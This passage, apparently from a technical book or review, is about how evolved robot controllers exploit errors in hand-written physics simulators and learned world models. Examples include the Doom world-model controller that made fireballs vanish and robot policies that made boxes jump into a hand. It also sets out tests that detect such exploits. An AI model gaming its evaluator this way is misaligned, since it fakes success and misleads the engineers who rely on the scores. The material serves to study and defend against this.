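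The valley was also the exception for CMA-ES, as the gaits it evolved there went faster on the other terrains. Both algorithms struggled to find effective gaits in the valley.

### One gait against a hundred

The comparison was uneven because it tested one CMA-ES gait on each new terrain but up to 100 gaits from the archive, counting only the best of them. Over five new terrains, this allowed up to 500 extra rollouts for the archive, a quarter of the original budget.

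Picking the best gait from an archive raises the score by itself, as it did with the best of 1,000 walkers. If the gaits in a full archive average 1 unit per second on a new terrain, and their speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of 100 reaches about 1.75. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the archive's best gait on the old terrain is not necessarily the one that does well on the new terrain.

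Two more experiments would make the comparison fairer. Testing only the archive gait that was fastest on the training terrain would show whether the quality-diversity algorithm produces sturdier individual gaits. Giving CMA-ES 100 rollouts on the new terrain, enough for five more generations of 20, would show whether a stored collection is better than a short period of further evolution.

A gait that loses less speed is also not necessarily faster. One that slows from 10 units per second to 6 is still faster than one that goes from 4 to 5, even though it looks more fragile. CMA-ES started at a higher speed on every terrain, so it had more speed to lose.

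For the same reason, the valley gaits are not necessarily robust. Ground that is easier to cross raises the speed of almost any gait. To separate the difficulty of the ground from the fit of the gait, an engineer can take gaits from two terrains and test each on both. Let *f*(A, B) be the speed on terrain B of a gait that evolved on terrain A. The average home advantage is

*S* = ½ [*f*(A, A) + *f*(B, B) − *f*(A, B) − *f*(B, A)]

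If speed were simply the sum of the gait's general quality and the ease of the ground, *S* would be zero. Suppose a gait from the valley moves at 1 unit per second in the valley and 3 on the flat, while a gait from the flat moves at 6 on the flat and 0.5 in the valley. The valley gait is three times as fast on the flat as in the valley, but *S* is 1.75, so both gaits are still specialists.

Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) made a more even comparison in *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*. They used three algorithms to evolve robots built from up to 20 modules, with a sine wave controlling each joint. One algorithm selected for distance alone, and another also rewarded diversity. The third, MAP-Elites, is a widely used quality-diversity algorithm, and it filled a grid of robots sorted by their numbers of fixed and moving modules. They then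 moved the entire population from each algorithm to two harder terrains, where MAP-Elites regained performance better than the other two.

This supports the idea that a varied collection is a good starting point on new terrain. It is weaker evidence about controllers, because the robots' bodies also evolved and the variety was in those bodies. MAP-Elites had also produced the best robots before the move to new terrain, unlike the quality-diversity algorithm in Daly's experiment. Nordmoen and colleagues explain that changing a modular body often ruins the control that worked with the old one, so a search that rewards only distance can get stuck. Daly's robot had a fixed body and only five parameters, which made the problem much easier for CMA-ES.

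An archive is therefore useful because it offers alternatives when the current gait fails. In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) give the same reason for wanting diverse controllers, and add that hand-chosen measures of behaviour restrict the variety an algorithm can find. Daly's archives, for example, vary in squish and wobble, but neither measures how high the robot lifts its feet, which might matter most on a new set of spikes. *AutoQD* therefore derives its measures from the situations each controller encounters and the commands it gives in them.

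Testing the archive's gaits on new terrain also takes time. If a robot tried 100 gaits for 25 seconds each, it would need about 42 minutes to find the best. Daly and colleagues suggest training a neural network to choose a gait when the terrain changes. The archive also goes out of date, because its stored speeds come from the old terrain. It may have discarded a gait that was slightly slower there but would have been the best on the new terrain. *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* (Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2024) notes that most quality-diversity methods assume a task that never changes, and proposes a way to keep the archive up to date when it does.

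### Gaits evolved on real floors

Gaits evolved without a simulator also become fitted to their terrain. In *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*, Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005) evolved gaits directly on Sony's robot dogs, which measured how fast and how straight they moved. Gaits evolved on an early prototype often performed quite differently on another surface or another robot of the same type. The motor commands did not respond to sensors.

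Hornby and colleagues suspected that their carpet was too smooth. They reasoned that a gait that works on one surface should also work on easier ones, but not necessarily on harder ones. For their next robot, the first AIBO, they laid six plastic rods across the carpet. Low steps hadn't tripped the robot on bare carpet, but now its feet caught on the rods and it fell, so evolution selected gaits with higher steps.

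They ran evolution three times with the rods and three times without, for 500 evaluations each. They then tested the best gait from each surface on four kinds of surface and three robots. The gait evolved on the carpet with rods was faster on all four. They compared only one gait from each surface, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but it fits Daly's finding that archives from the narrowest spikes transferred best. Further evolution on the rough surface produced a gait that reached nine metres per minute, which Sony used in the consumer AIBO.

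In *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied how evolved solutions change with the surface. Their four-legged robot, DyRET, can lengthen its own legs, so evolution could adjust the legs as well as the gait. They ran evolution five times on a hard carpet and five times on a soft one, with 256 trials per run, and selected for both speed and stability.

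The best solutions on the hard carpet used the whole range of lower-leg lengths, while all but one of those on the soft carpet kept the lower leg within the shortest 40% of its range. The path of the foot also differed, mainly where it left the ground, with a sharp turn on the soft carpet and a rounder curve on the hard one. Nygaard and colleagues suggest that the sharper turn was possible because the soft carpet damped the movement. Speeds above 15 metres per minute appeared only on the hard carpet, probably because longer legs swing the feet faster.

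They then chose six solutions from each carpet at random and ran each of them 20 times on four carpets, two of which were new. For each solution, they calculated how far apart its speed and stability were on each pair of carpets, on a normalised scale. The averages were:

| | Hard, coarse | Soft, fine | Soft, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, fine | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.108 |
| Hard, coarse | | 0.082 | 0.106 |
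| Soft, fine | | | 0.048 |

The gaits had evolved on the two fine carpets. Their results were most alike on carpets of the same hardness, even when the texture was new. An engineer can therefore make a reasonable guess at how a gait will do on one soft floor from its results on another. But these numbers measure only how similar the results were, so they do not establish a home advantage. That would require comparing both groups of solutions on both training carpets, as in the formula for *S*.

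*Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* used the same robot but evolved its gaits in simulation with CMA-ES. One controller had a fixed rhythm, while the other used force sensors in the feet to speed up or slow down each leg. The robot walked farther with the fixed rhythm in simulation, but that controller's performance dropped much more on the real robot. In the second half of the real trials, after the sensor-based controller had coordinated the legs, the robot walked equally far with either controller.

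The researchers then tested the best controller of each type on two carpets, a hard one with large knots and a soft one with a thick pile. The robot's largest tilt, their measure of stability, hardly changed from the ordinary floor, but the robot covered less distance, about half as much on the more difficult carpet. Similar stability is weak evidence that a gait suits the ground, because a robot that makes little progress may not tilt much either, and both controllers sometimes left the robot with a leg stuck.

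This experiment separates two losses that are easy to confuse. The drop from the simulator to the laboratory floor may come from errors in the simulated physics. The researchers blame mainly the slight bending of real parts and the robot's trailing cables, both of which the simulator left out. Simulator errors are not needed to explain the further drop on the carpets, because both the floor and the carpets were real. However, the size of that drop is uncertain, because the experiment used only one controller of each type and ten trials per surface.

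### Specialist or simulator exploit

Nygaard evolved gaits without a simulator, so they cannot have exploited one. Evolution still produced different legs and foot paths for hard and soft carpet. A gait can therefore get its speed from real properties of one terrain and lose that speed where those properties are missing. Such a gait may be what an engineer wants for a robot that will only work on one factory floor.

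Evolving gaits on hardware can still produce false gains. Errors in the distance sensor on Hornby's robots, unrelated to the terrain, occasionally gave a gait a much higher score than it deserved, which pulled the search towards poor gaits. The program therefore retested a gait after it had served as a parent four times.

Tanaka and Aranha write that their jumping robots were able to "exploit the simulation". The only explanation they report is that the course never changed. They report no faulty contact or impossible force behind the jumps. Similar jumps might work on an exact physical copy of the course, at least for a while. But if each real jump fell short or long by about two centimetres at random, the robot would typically be six centimetres off its planned take-off point after nine jumps.

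A controller fitted to the layout of the ground is more fragile than one fitted to its softness or friction. A carpet is equally soft wherever the robot starts, but a memorized series of jumps works only on the right course and from the right starting point. Moving the start by half the width of a bump would disrupt the jumps, even with the same terrain and physics.

Failure on new terrain is thus poor evidence that a controller exploits the simulator. Suppose that 80% of specialists fail on a certain new terrain, but only 60% of controllers that use an exploit do, because some errors in the simulator's contact physics can be exploited almost anywhere. A failure would then multiply the odds that a gait relies on an exploit by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, making an exploit slightly less likely. If exploits depended more on the exact shape of the ground than specialists did, the same failure would make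 an exploit more likely.

Training on many terrains can make a specialized gait more general, but fixing a gait that draws energy from a contact error requires training with more accurate physics, or at least varied physics. Daly's CMA-ES gaits could be either type. Tuning five numbers to one set of spikes would explain their loss of speed, but the team tested them in only one simulator. The same goes for the gaits in the archives.

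## Exploiting a learned simulator

The simulators described so far run on rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a world model is a neural network that learns its rules from recordings of what a robot or game character sensed, which command it received and what happened next. To run a rollout, a program gives the network a starting state and the controller's first command, then feeds each predicted state back in with the controller's next command. A second network, or an extra output of the same one, usually supplies the reward.

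World models are attractive where motion is easier to record than to describe in equations. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) gives folding a T-shirt as an example.

Training a world model reduces its average error over the recordings, so rare situations have little influence. If a robot lies on its back in one recorded state out of 10,000, a network that is wrong by a metre in those states and perfect everywhere else has an average error of a tenth of a millimetre. But a controller that throws the robot on its back at the start spends the rest of the rollout in states where the predictions are wrong by a metre. If those errors raise the controller's score, selection favours it, just as it favours controllers that exploit errors in hand-written physics. The world model's errors are harder to correct than a faulty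 collision routine because they are spread over many weights.

### Monsters that never fire

The best-known case involves an evolved controller from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The task is a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. A rollout ends after 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and an average of 750 over 100 rollouts counts as solving the task.

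Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 rollouts of the game with random commands. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second network, with a memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. Together, the networks formed a world model that could replace the game. They then used CMA-ES to evolve a controller for survival time inside the world model and tested it in the real game.

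In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs during some rollouts. If a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish, which no movement does in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller also received the second network's memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. The controller was only a weighted sum with 1,088 parameters, so even a simple controller can find exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

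### Too little and too much randomness

The second network did not predict a single next state. It gave probabilities for several possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding its fire, and the program drew one at random. A setting called the temperature, *τ*, controls how random the draw is. The usual rule raises each probability *p*ᵢ to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to one:

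*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*τ*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*τ*)

If a monster has a 5% chance of firing at a temperature of 1, the chance rises to 9.4% at 1.3 and falls to 0.3% at 0.5. At 0.1 it is less than one in a trillion.

Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 rollouts of the real game. The table gives the average survival time and its standard deviation.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
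|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random commands scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820.

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters could not fire whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have survived to the end, so selection did not favour dodging, and the selected controller did slightly worse in the real game than random commands. Raising the temperature made the model more random, and the monsters fired again. The added randomness also made exploits harder, because a trick for extinguishing a fireball works only if the model responds the same way each time.

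At a temperature of 1.15, the world model was harder than the game, and the controller survived longer in the game than in training. The controller evolved at 1.30 did worse. Fireballs move more erratically at high temperatures and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, so survival depends less on skill and selection is less able to favor better controllers. The controller evolved at 1.30 did play more consistently, however, with a quarter of the standard deviation in survival time.

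Changing the temperature does not correct the model, which could not keep track of how many monsters there were. The score in the world model fell with every increase in temperature, so an engineer who chose by that score would have picked 0.10, the worst of the five settings in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the real game.

### Robots in video world models

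Recent world models generate video of a robot at work. The robot's controller is usually a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands. Engineers first train it to imitate human demonstrations and may then improve it with reinforcement learning inside the world model.

Demonstrations mostly show success, so world models trained on them tend to predict success too often. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, describes a recording in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton. Given the same task, a world model produced a flawless video of the robot lifting it.

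In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this optimism with a simulated arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. They kept the controller fixed and moved the bowl, either within the range of positions in the world model's training data or outside it. They compared the world model's predicted success rates with those in LIBERO, a hand-written simulator that stood in for reality. Each success rate comes from 25 rollouts.

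| Task and bowl position | Success in LIBERO | Original world model | Corrected world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, unfamiliar | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, unfamiliar | 68% | 88% | 76% |

The corrected model was trained further using a second network, which compared its videos with recordings of the same commands and penalised differences in how the scene changed. Neither model had been used to train this controller, so the 36% is an error that a search could exploit, not one that this controller had learned to exploit.

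Search does find errors in learned simulators. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) tested a controller from DIAMOND, a system that trains controllers inside a learned model of Atari games. In all 48 runs of Pong, the model predicted a higher score than the controller achieved in the real game, by about 12 points per 1,000 steps. In a separate test, a program that used a world model to plan its commands failed on 23 of 30 problems, and the model had predicted success for most of those failures.

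*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examined planners that search for command sequences with the cross-entropy method, a close relative of CMA-ES. Some of the plans exploited errors in the world model, and limiting the size of the commands only partly prevented this.

World models can also underestimate how well a controller performs. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared its own world model with a publicly available one on eight controllers. The public model's estimates for the three best controllers were 12 to 18 percentage points too low. A search in that model could pass over good controllers, and an engineer who tested only the winner would not discover the mistake. *PrimeSim*'s model ranked all eight correctly.

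*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found a strong correlation between predicted and real success, especially when the background changed or extra objects appeared. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model that ranks familiar controllers correctly may misrank a controller that visits new states or exploits an artefact.

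Training in a flawed world model can still help. Liu and colleagues ran three controllers on a real two-armed robot, with 50 trials on each of four tasks. The controller that had only imitated demonstrations succeeded in 31% of trials. Reinforcement learning raised this to 39% in the original world model and to 51% in the corrected one. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) reports a larger gain from repairing a world model. A controller trained in the original model succeeded in 46% of real trials, and one trained in the repaired model succeeded in 76.5%. The operator did not know which controller was running.

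Both comparisons suggest that flaws in the model lowered real performance, but they do not establish how much of the drop came from controllers exploiting those flaws. Controllers that start from demonstrations begin near the recorded data. An evolutionary algorithm that starts from random controllers probably passes through many more states outside that data, so its results could be worse.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

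One defence is to train several world models on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights. Such a group is called an ensemble. Its members tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are thin, so the program can subtract a penalty for disagreement:

adjusted reward = *r* − *κu*

*r* is the average predicted reward, *u* is the standard deviation of the predictions and *κ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five models predict that a normal step will move a robot 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 centimetres, but that a strange roll will move it −5, 3, 22, 30 and 40. The roll has the higher average, 18 compared with 10, but with *κ* = 1 its adjusted reward is 1.3 and the step's is 9.4.

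An ensemble misses errors that its members share. If nearly every recorded grasp succeeds, all five models may confidently predict that the next one will too. Ha and Schmidhuber had noted that uncertainty estimates help only to some extent.

Amigo and colleagues found a similar problem with a single model's estimate of its own uncertainty. They drew eight predictions for each of 64 recorded trajectories. The ratio of the predictions' spread to their error was 0.67 for a large video model but only 0.28 for a smaller one, which they call "confidently wrong". Controllers trained with the smaller model alone failed all ten real trials on each of three tasks.

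Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to recognise unreliable video. It gives each short clip a score *H* between 0 and 1, and the program reduces the reward *R* accordingly:

adjusted reward = (1 − *αH*) · *R*

With a weak penalty (*α* = 0.1), unreliable clips still influenced training, and the controllers improved slowly. A penalty that is too strong discards clips that look imperfect but are useful. The best value of *α* was 0.3 for two groups of simulated tasks and 1 for a third, where errors built up more.

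Under this formula, a controller that cannot yet do the task still gains from a false success. With *α* = 0.3, a false success with an unreliability score of 0.8 keeps 76% of its reward, whereas a failure gets nothing. Chen and colleagues also caution that their score, which combines image quality with measures of depth and motion, does not guarantee correct physics. On a real humanoid, their controller succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for a rival method and 27 before reinforcement learning, but these differences are too small to support firm conclusions.

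### Shorter rollouts

Errors also build up because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If each step adds one millimetre of error and existing error grows by 10% per step, the total is 16 millimetres after 10 steps and 1.2 metres after 50. Many methods therefore start from a recorded state and stop after a few steps.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it scores one controller above another that performs better in reality. The paper proves that, for large sets of controllers, a model can avoid such reversals only by ranking all the controllers in their true order or giving them all the same score. This does not mean that a search will find a reversal, or that the reversal will be large. The paper therefore also analyzes reversals above a chosen size, and derives a "safe horizon" within which they cannot happen.

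A simple version of the argument uses a rollout of *H* steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If each prediction is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the rollout has gone wrong by step *t* with probability at most *tε*. Adding up the steps gives

|*J*_model − *J*_real| ≤ *ε* · *H*(*H* + 1) / 2

where *J* is the controller's expected score. For *ε* = 0.001, the scores can differ by at most 0.055 out of 10 after 10 steps, but by about 500 out of 1,000 after 1,000 steps. The limit on *ε* has to hold in every state the controller can reach, however, and a low average error on the recordings does not ensure that. The model of the robot on its back would break the guarantee at the first step.

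Short rollouts also leave out what happens later. A lunge may score well for ten steps and end in a fall at the twentieth. The usual solution is to train another network to estimate future reward, but the search can exploit that network's errors too.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started some rollouts just before the point where the controller tended to fail, such as a difficult grasp, so that the learned simulator did not have to predict the whole approach. This raised average success across two groups of LIBERO tasks from 79.7% to 82.5%. Starting late cannot help if the simulator gets the grasp itself wrong.

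### Fresh data from the real environment

The most direct remedy is to run the controller in the real environment, record what happens and retrain the world model. Amigo and colleagues did this with a humanoid robot that had to lift a box by its soft handle. In the original world model, one controller moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into the hand's grasp. In another rollout, the hand stayed at a distance and drew the box towards it by an "invisible force".

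The team ran the exploiting controllers on the real robot and added the recordings to the training data. They repeated this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. The final controller lifted the box in 8 of 10 real trials, compared with 7 for a controller that imitated demonstrations. These trials compared training methods, so they do not measure how much the seven repairs helped.

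Jiang and colleagues measured the benefit of fresh data in LIBERO. During reinforcement learning, success in the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. When the world model was trained on 1,500 rollouts from the original controller, the final success rate averaged 75.8%. Adding 1,000 rollouts from the same controller raised it only to 77.5%, but adding 1,000 from the partly trained controller instead raised it to 82.5%. These fresh rollouts covered the states that the new controller had begun to visit.

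Those recordings go out of date as the controller changes again, and repeating the process does not always improve the controller. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced an earlier method that alternates between updating the world model and the controller. On one simulated task, the controller's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after the first round and to 14% after the second.

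Training a model on new failures can also make it more pessimistic without making it much better at telling good commands from bad ones. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), this reduced a model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model gave lower values to both successful and failing actions. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so a search would still choose the same controller.

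## Tests that expose a simulator exploit

An engineer who doubts a winning controller can replay it with one thing changed and check whether it still scores well. Some of these tests take minutes, while others take weeks and need a robot. It makes sense to run the quick ones first, although each of them misses some errors.

### Watching the motion

The easiest test is to play back the rollout, without changing anything, and look for movements that a real body could not make, such as a foot sinking into the floor or a leap without a push.

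Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, scoring each one by how high its lowest block rose. Some very tall creatures scored almost ten times as well as the earlier jumpers. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each was a heavy head on a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

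This was a loophole in the fitness formula. More technical tests would have found nothing wrong, because the physics was correct. Watching the simulation works less well for small errors, because the walk can still look normal.

### Checking the energy

On fixed ground, a robot's energy has to come from its motors or from energy it has already stored. To check this, the engineer reruns the rollout and records the torque *τ* and turning speed *ω* of every joint. In one update of length *h*, a motor does about *τωh* of work, and adding these amounts up gives the total motor work *W*. Let Δ*E* be the change in the robot's mechanical energy, including energy stored in its height and springs, and let *D* be the energy that friction, damping and impacts remove. The energy without a source is then

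*R* = Δ*E* + *D* − *W*

In an accurate simulation, *R* is close to zero. Suppose the motors do 20 joules of work and friction removes 30, but the robot ends with 2 joules more than it started with. *R* is then 12 joules, which must have come from the simulator.

Without a record of *D*, the engineer can check only that the robot gained no more energy than its motors supplied. The robot in the example would pass, because 2 joules is well below 20. Some simulators calculate part of the energy balance. Algoryx, a maker of physics simulation software, documents an "energy manager" that reports how much energy a body lost to damping and external forces in the last time step. But it treats all external forces as losses, so an engineer needs to know what each figure includes.

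*R* may not be zero even for a sound gait. Legged Robotics compared five physics engines, partly by how well they conserved the energy and momentum of a simulated four-legged robot. Three of the engines can push overlapping bodies apart with an artificial force. This force adds energy and momentum with no physical source, so Legged Robotics switched it off for most tests. An engineer who leaves it on should compare the suspicious gait's *R* with that of an ordinary gait in the same simulator.

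Engineers can also check whether a simulator conserves energy without running a gait. *Dojo* (2022), which introduces a physics engine of the same name, describes a test with no gravity, contact, springs or damping. The researchers sent the motors random commands for one second, then tracked the energy for 100 seconds. The energy only oscillated slightly, and smaller time steps reduced the oscillation. Because the test leaves out contact, it can find integration errors but not contact errors.

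Contact is harder to check, because working robots conserve neither energy nor momentum, as Erez, Tassa and Todorov point out in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. One case with a known answer is a cube sliding across a floor, for which *Contact Models in Robotics* calculated how fast friction should drain the cube's energy. A solver for the full contact problem matched the calculation closely, while the convex model, the type that MuJoCo and Drake use, differed from it significantly.

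An energy check would miss an error that cancels friction, because the foot then slides without losing energy and the simulator does not need to add any.

### Changing the time step

Halving the time step shrinks the numerical errors described earlier, so a score that depends on them should fall. The controller still has to issue commands at the same moments, so a command that used to last for two updates now has to last for four. Otherwise the test also changes how quickly the controller reacts.

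If the false gain shrinks in proportion to the time step, two rollouts are enough to estimate the score *S* without it:

*S*(0) ≈ 2*S*(*h*/2) − *S*(*h*)

If the simulation error is proportional to the time step, a gait that covers 5.0 metres at the original step and 3.1 metres at half the step would cover about 1.2 metres without the error. A third rollout at a quarter of the step tests that assumption, because it should give about 2.15 metres if the assumption holds.

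A chaotic gait can also lose its score in this test, since any change in the time step sends it along a different path. To allow for this when comparing physics engines, Erez and colleagues computed a reference trajectory with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond, then simulated short pieces of it with larger time steps and measured how far each piece strayed from the reference. They kept the pieces short because some of the deviation over longer stretches might have been physically correct.

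*CENIC* (2025) describes a newer kind of integrator that changes its time step during the rollout to meet a chosen accuracy. In a scene with thin objects and heavy arms, fixed-step methods let objects rattle or pass through each other. *CENIC*'s integrator removed these errors and still ran more than three times as fast as real time. An engineer could replay a suspicious gait with this integrator instead of repeatedly halving the step.

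A smaller time step does not correct errors unrelated to step size, such as a wrong friction coefficient or a bug in the code that handles colliding corners.

### Changing the integrator or contact solver

If a gait's score disappears with a more accurate integrator, integration errors probably produced much of it. Switching integrators can be as simple as changing one setting. *Mechanical Models II*, a guide to the ArtiSynth simulation package, lists forward Euler, symplectic Euler and fourth-order Runge–Kutta among the options.

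Contact errors can come from the contact model or from a solver that stops before it converges. An engineer can test for the second by keeping the model the same and allowing the solver more iterations. In one experiment in *Contact Models in Robotics*, a 1,000-kilogram cube rested on a one-gram cube. Solvers that treat contacts one at a time ran out of iterations and produced unrealistic motion, while solvers that treat all the contacts together handled the stack. A robot with a heavy body and very light feet poses a milder version of this problem.

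The more accurate contact model can also fail. On bumpy, slippery ground, the solver for the full contact problem sometimes ran out of iterations and violated the contact rules. An engineer should therefore check that the solver converged before treating its result as correct. Changing the solver also does not fix errors in collision detection.

### Changing the start and the ground

An engineer can check whether a score was lucky by running the controller 20 times, each time shifting the starting position by less than anyone could control on a real robot, such as a tenth of a millimetre. If the original score is far above the others, the controller probably found one favourable path. The physics engine may add to the variation in scores. *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* compared how predictably four engines responded to small changes in the starting state. Repeating the 20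 runs with a smaller time step helps to distinguish variation caused by the engine from real chaos in the robot's motion.

This test misses exploits that work from almost any position. Cheney's vibrating robots, for example, would probably have drifted just as well from a slightly different start.

Testing on held-out terrain takes more work because someone has to build the terrain. A sharp drop in score suggests specialization to the training terrain more than a simulator exploit. But if the same generator produced both the training terrain and the new courses, they may share regularities. *FCTS* (2026) trained controllers for four-legged robots on generated terrain but tested them on courses built from scans of industrial and disaster-response sites.

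### Searching for failures

Random variations can miss rare failures, so some researchers search for failures directly. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network, called an adversary, to make a simulated four-legged robot fall. The robot walked forward on flat ground while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The adversary made the robot fall every time, while four standard tests with random pushes in the same range caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

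One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to try to make the robot fall, using joysticks to push it and change its commands. Only three succeeded, and the fastest took 4.0 seconds. An adversary with similar restrictions took 1.4 seconds on average.

A robot running a more robust controller, which a winning team had used in an underground robotics competition, fell only when the adversary combined at least two types of interference from among false orientation readings, misleading speed commands and small pushes on the feet. Shi and colleagues tested false readings and misleading commands together on the physical robot, keeping the orientation errors within three degrees. The robot's own orientation estimates were sometimes wrong by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. The robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, but stayed upright in both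 when the errors were at most two degrees.

The real-world test mattered because an adversary can also exploit simulator errors. It might make a robot fall by triggering a faulty contact that exists only in the simulator.

Evolution can also search for difficult terrain. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, 2025) evolved courses for a simulated two-legged robot and sorted them by the problems they caused, such as stumbling or veering off course. Tiny differences at the start could change the outcome, so they ran the robot 20 times on each course and favoured courses where it failed in the same way each time.

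After about eight hours and four million rollouts, Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues had 930 courses. One showed that the robot kept turning to one side on a narrow platform, but only when the platform was a particular width. They note that they might not have found this with hand-made courses alone.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) applies a similar search to robot arms, looking for small changes to an object's shape that make the controller fail. Some of these failures also occurred on real robots.

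### Running a second simulator

Testing the controller in a second simulator can change the collision detection, contact model and integrator all at once, but an engineer first has to rebuild the robot and its surroundings there. As with a pseudo-reality, a large drop in score suggests that the controller depends on something specific to the first simulator.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found an exploit this way in walking controllers trained in world models built from recordings of a four-legged robot. In world models that used a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 rollouts ended in a fall, but the same controllers fell in all 80 rollouts in a physics simulator. The recordings contained no falls, so the world models had not learned to predict them.

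With hand-written simulators, the test result can depend heavily on which second simulator the engineer chooses. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 14 recorded movements. They matched friction, motor settings and other physical properties across simulators as closely as they could. A rollout counted as a failure if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives the success rates.

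| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

An engineer who tested the Genesis controllers only in IsaacSim might consider them fairly reliable, while IsaacGym would suggest that they were almost useless.

These drops do not prove that the controllers exploited a bug. Morgenstein (2026) warns in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that parameters fitted to a real robot in one simulator may not carry over to another, because simulators implement physics differently. A sound controller could therefore fail the test. In *UniLab* (2026), walking controllers trained in either of two simulators completed all 100 test rollouts in both. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an error that both simulators share.

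Controllers can also get different results in two simulators when no search has selected them for their score in either. In *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?*, Juhasz and Pfister (2026) asked the language model Claude Opus 5 to write 16 programs that steered a four-legged robot through a building. The robot had to make four trips in 180 seconds, and a door on the shortest route closed after the second trip. For eight of the programs, the model also received a paper on route planning.

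One simulator was kinematic, which means that it moved the robot exactly as commanded and ignored forces and balance. The other, Isaac Sim, simulated the physics, and a separate, ready-trained controller moved the legs. The programs succeeded as follows:

| Result | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Succeeded in both simulators | 7 |
| Failed in both | 3 |
| Succeeded only in the kinematic simulator | 4 |
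| Succeeded only in Isaac Sim | 2 |

Six of the 16 programs therefore succeeded in one simulator and failed in the other. All four that succeeded only in the kinematic simulator came from the group that had received the paper. Juhasz and Pfister suggest that following a stored route may work less well when the robot's gait does not take it exactly where the program commands. Each program ran only once in Isaac Sim, so chance may explain some of the differences.

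The programs were not optimised against either simulator, so the study shows that verdicts depend on the simulator, not that any program exploited one. It also suggests that an engineer who moves an evolved controller to a second simulator should move some hand-written ones too, as a control, since only a drop in performance that is unusually large compared with theirs is good evidence of an exploit.

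### Trying the real robot

Running the controller on the physical robot is the most relevant test, but it is also the most expensive, and a failure does not show what caused it. To avoid damage, Shi and colleagues stopped their trials just before the robot fell.

Testing in a good second simulator can sometimes predict whether a controller will work on the real machine. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) tested three controllers in a simulator that modeled soil more accurately than the training simulator, and then on a real excavator. One controller succeeded more than 90% of the time in both tests, while the other two stayed below 20%. Because these differences were so large, the study provides little evidence about whether a second simulator can rank controllers of similar quality.

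### Two gaits with equal fitness

In this invented example, gaits A and B both cover 5.0 metres in ten seconds on the same bumpy course, so an evolutionary algorithm would rate them equally. An engineer then tests both. Where a test uses several rollouts, the distance given is the average, with the range in brackets.

| Test | Gait A | Gait B |
|---|---|---|
| Original rollout | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Energy without a source | 14 J | under 0.1 J |
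| Half the time step | 3.1 m | 1.7 m |
| More accurate contact solver | 2.6 m | 2.9 m |
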